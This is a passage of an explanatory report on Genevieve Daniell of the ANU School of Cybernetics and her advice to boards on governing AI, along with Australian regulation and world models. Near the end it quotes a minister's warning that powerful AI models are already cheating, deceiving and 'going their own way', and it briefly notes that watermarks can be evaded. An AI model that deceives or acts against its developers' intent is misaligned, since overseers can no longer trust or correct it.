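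The School has also been teaching the public about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In August 2026 it reported on "unplugged" workshops, which explain programming and language models without a computer. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and people can make a very crude one by hand. They tally which word follows which in a short story, then roll dice to pick each new word, with common pairs more likely to come up. The School had run a session like this for political and social scientists that June.

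That September the School reported that Daniell had been elected to a "global system research role" and linked her election to the legacy of cybernetics at ANU. The headline did not name the organisation or the position.

Meanwhile, ANU was reorganising. When it chose Aaron Quigley to lead a new College of Systems and Society from January 2026, an interim vice-chancellor, Rebekah Brown, had replaced Bell (ANU Reporter). Quigley came from Data61, the 3A Institute's founding partner. ANU's research portal still lists the School under the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics, but that entry may be out of date.

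Daniell's only published remark on organisational difficulties is from 2024, when she was asked what had been hardest in her first six months. She said it was keeping the School strategically aligned, both internally and with its college and the university. She called the challenges "big in an organisational sense" but did not mention job cuts or a restructure, and she gave her colleagues much of the credit for making the rest easy.

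## What does she say about governing AI?

Daniell's public advice on AI is mostly for people who run organisations. She wants them to find out what an AI system depends on and whom it affects, and she holds boards responsible for checking the risks. She has said much less about what the law should require of AI companies, and apparently nothing in public about keeping the most advanced models under control.

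She gave her fullest account of governing AI in *Interview Of The Week* (July 2025) in The Innovator, a subscription newsletter on business and technology. The interview was published shortly after she spoke at a World Economic Forum meeting in China.

### AI as a system

Daniell says that technology frightens many leadership teams because most people in charge have no technical background. She recommends treating AI as a system and examining its parts. This system consists of a model and the data, hardware, energy, people and organisations that it depends on and affects. A director who can't follow a model's mathematics can still ask who supplies its data or what happens when it stops working.

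The School of Cybernetics used to open its executive courses by asking people to draw an AI expert. They often drew a man with a briefcase, along with spreadsheets and graphs. Daniell says today's experts include lawyers, engineers, artists and content creators, who each know one part of the system and in some cases work outside the organisation. She asks leaders to work out which parts nobody understands, and she thinks some of the biggest gaps in understanding are in the boardroom.

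This is a loose use of "expert". An illustrator may know better than any engineer what an image generator does to her trade, but she probably can't tell whether it leaks private data. Dividing up the questions only helps if someone matches each one to a person who can answer it.

Some evidence suggests that leaders overrate how well they are governing AI. *Artificial Intelligence for People*, a report published by the ANU School of Cybernetics and AFRAN for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, cites a survey of 413 Australian executives responsible for AI development. Of these, 78% believed that their organisation's AI systems followed the country's voluntary ethics principles, but only 29% of organisations had put responsible AI practices in place. Daniell advised on the report and headed both bodies that published it.

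### What a board should check

Daniell starts with the energy, water and human labour that an organisation's AI systems use. According to the Paris report, data centres used about 1 to 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2022, and the International Energy Agency warned that their consumption could double by 2026. An Australian Senate committee found that the environmental effects run from training a model to scrapping the equipment (Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 6*). A company that counts only the electricity its staff use when they run a tool will therefore miss much of the environmental effect.

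She also wants leaders to know where their data goes and where the computers that process it are located, which she says many senior executives don't know. A survey in the Paris report supports her concern about data. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, asked 2,600 security and privacy professionals in 12 countries about generative AI. Although one would expect these people to be the most careful, 48% admitted entering non-public company information into such tools.

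She also asks what values and biases are built into a product, and whether climate disruption or political conflict could cut off a supplier. She sees benefits too, since the same organisation could use AI to check its supply chains or track its carbon emissions, water use and effects on biodiversity and local communities.

Daniell leaves each organisation to choose "a desired and actionable level of robustness and responsibility". She doesn't say how much energy use is too much, or how biased a product can be before a board should reject it. This flexibility is reasonable in advice meant for organisations as different as banks and hospitals, but it also lets a careless board set a low standard.

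### Scenarios and recovery

Daniell proposes that an organisation gather people with different expertise to work out how a cyberattack, another pandemic, extreme weather or a scandal would affect things such as AI systems, physical infrastructure and people's health. The organisation would then build the results into its long-term plans, watch for early signs of these events and train staff to respond.

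She looks for participants who connect others or see things differently, and she would often move them from their normal workplace to a "social island" where they have permission to play. They might build something, act out a situation or break a system to see what else fails.

Daniell accepts that no organisation can prevent every failure, so she also asks how an organisation would recover from one and what it would learn. She finds that organisations whose reputations have already been damaged are the most open to this kind of work. That is believable but a little discouraging, since the work is most useful before the damage is done.

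She offers no measurements of whether scenario exercises reduce losses. Her evidence is her experience advising organisations. The School she directs runs courses of this kind, so she knows the method but also has a stake in it.

### An illustration: a water utility buys a forecasting tool

Suppose a water utility buys an AI tool that predicts how much water each district will use tomorrow. Operators use the forecasts to decide how much to pump into each reservoir overnight, when electricity is cheap. This example was invented for this report to illustrate questions that Daniell asks.

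The utility would first consider energy, water and labour. It might compare the electricity saved on pumping with the electricity used for computing, and ask whether the data centre takes its cooling water from a dry catchment. The supplier's quote may leave out the labour needed to check the forecasts and repair the meters.

The next question would be where the data is stored and where the model runs. Household meter readings can reveal when a family is away, so the utility needs to know who can see them. If the model runs overseas, a broken network connection could leave the operators without a forecast on the hottest day of the year.

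The question about values and biases includes what the supplier trained the tool to do well. Suppose the supplier judges it by total error across the network, and one small town uses 2% of the water. A forecast 30% too low for that town adds an error equal to only 0.6% of the network's water use, yet the town could run dry. This measure also counts a forecast that is too high as equally bad, although that mistake only wastes some pumping. The supplier may never have thought of either choice as a value judgement.

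The utility would ask what happens if the vendor fails, raises its price or changes the model without notice. It may find that the vendor rents computing from a single cloud company.

Finally, the utility would bring together operators, a lawyer, a meter technician, a nurse from the local hospital and someone from the small town. They could work through a scenario in which attackers disable the tool during a heatwave. Preventive measures might include separating the tool from the pump controls. For recovery, the operators could practise forecasting by hand for a day and agree who has authority to switch the tool off. The board would check that somebody has done all this.

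### At the World Economic Forum

Daniell has made similar points in her work on the Forum's technology list. At the 2024 meeting in Dalian, she warned that new data centres were likely to take prime farmland and need a lot of water and energy, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cybernetics at the World Economic Forum 'Summer Davos'* (2024). She linked this to another entry on the list, elastocalorics, materials that warm up under mechanical stress and cool when the stress is released. She argued that new forms of heating and cooling could matter a great deal because so many new technologies will use more energy and water.

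She also asked how to help start-up founders make very small adjustments, for example to their algorithms, that could make a big difference overall. She wanted scientists and technologists to learn to act responsibly while they are still developing a product. Founders can make a model use less energy, but governments and much bigger companies usually decide where a large data centre goes.

In 2025 Daniell joined the list's steering committee and spoke at its launch in Tianjin, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Convergence, trust, technology and cybernetics at the World Economic Forum* (2025). Much of that year's list, including structural batteries, osmotic power and drugs for neurodegenerative disease, had little to do with AI. Her remarks on trust are the most relevant to AI governance. She noted that a recent Forum risk report had ranked misinformation among the largest risks,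 and said many of the new technologies concern how people can "trust and verify" information.

One of them is generative watermarking. The company running an AI generator hides a pattern in the text, images or sound it produces, and a detector later looks for that pattern. According to the Forum's list, people can evade watermarks and the industry lacks common standards. Material without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because some generators don't add one.

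Collaborative sensing, also on the list, uses AI to link sensors in homes, vehicles and cities, for instance to control traffic. Daniell's questions to boards about data flows apply to it. She told The Innovator that faster networks had helped make it practical, and advised executives to watch for older technologies that become useful when something else improves.

### Has she called for binding rules?

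Daniell has contributed to Australian debates on regulation, but it is hard to tell what she thinks the law should be. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists a submission by her and three School colleagues, Andrew Meares, Maia Gould and Matthew Holt, to the Senate's 2024 inquiry into adopting AI. The School also answered a senator's question about South Korea's ban on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images and voices) in elections, but this does not mean it endorses the ban.

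The School came closer to taking a position in October 2024, when Daniell was running it. The federal government had proposed mandatory guardrails, which are legal duties for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. In its response, the School asked the government to count environmental harm when deciding which systems are high-risk (ANU School of Cybernetics and AFRAN). A system could then fall under the rules because of the water or energy it uses, even if it never makes an unfair decision about anyone.

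The School also wanted developers to work with First Nations leaders and technologists from the early stages of design, and wanted Indigenous people to lead any use of their traditional knowledge. These requests suggest it accepted binding rules in principle and wanted them to cover more. The School responded as an institution, though Daniell presumably agreed with the response.

The Senate committee was more specific. In *Chapter 2* of its November 2024 final report (Parliament of Australia), it recommended a dedicated law that would cover the whole economy and class general-purpose models, such as language models, as high-risk. The chapter cites dozens of submissions but doesn't appear to cite Daniell's.

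The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response only in April 2026. That August, both houses of parliament set up a joint committee on AI, whose recommendations may shape regulation for years, according to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) in *From patchwork to playbook*. There is no public sign so far that Daniell has made a submission to the committee. Her known statements on AI from 2025 and 2026 come mainly from interviews and talks.

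### Advanced models and catastrophic risk

Her strongest warning about a particular kind of AI concerns world models, which learn to simulate how their surroundings behave. A robot could use one to predict what will happen to a chair before pushing it. After the Forum's 2026 meeting in Dalian, Daniell told ANU (2026) that world models offer enormous opportunity, especially for robots working alongside people, but also carry "considerable risk". She said this was the technology that would keep her up at night, and that companies, communities and governments haven't fully thought through what it means for AI to build simulated worlds.

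She compared world models with generative AI, which appeared on the Forum's 2023 list and quickly became part of everyday life. So she seems to worry, at least partly, that society will again adopt a technology before preparing for it. She didn't describe a specific way a world model could cause serious harm.

Daniell does not appear to have spoken publicly about alignment (getting AI to act as its developers and users intend) or about the risk that AI could cause a global catastrophe. In her 2025 scenarios, a cyberattack or a flood hits an organisation and may damage its AI, but the AI never causes the problem.

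That is a significant omission by 2026. In July, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton, warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (quoted in Weatherall, 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*). The government has set up an AI Safety Institute, which Charlton called a national testing capability. A board could easily add a deceptive model to Daniell's scenarios, but it would need specialist tests to tell whether it had such a model.

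### Who is responsible?

A systems view can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a failure involves the data supplier, the model developer, the cloud company, the operators and the weather, everyone involved can blame someone or something else. Daniell's advice could make this worse, because she wants people throughout an organisation to be responsible for security, not just its information chiefs.

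Daniell's closest answer is that the board must check AI risks. Staff across the organisation can share the work, but the directors remain responsible for making sure it is done. This addresses part of the problem, but she doesn't explain how to divide the blame between a board and its suppliers, or what should happen to directors who never ask about the risks.

Boards also need suppliers to answer their questions. When the Senate committee asked Amazon, Google and Meta how they used people's data to train AI, it found many of the replies opaque. Amazon said it did not disclose specific sources of its training data. Most boards would struggle to get information by asking when a parliamentary inquiry couldn't. This is the best argument for adding legal disclosure duties to advice like Daniell's. A large customer can refuse to buy, but a small utility with only one suitable vendor has much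 less leverage.
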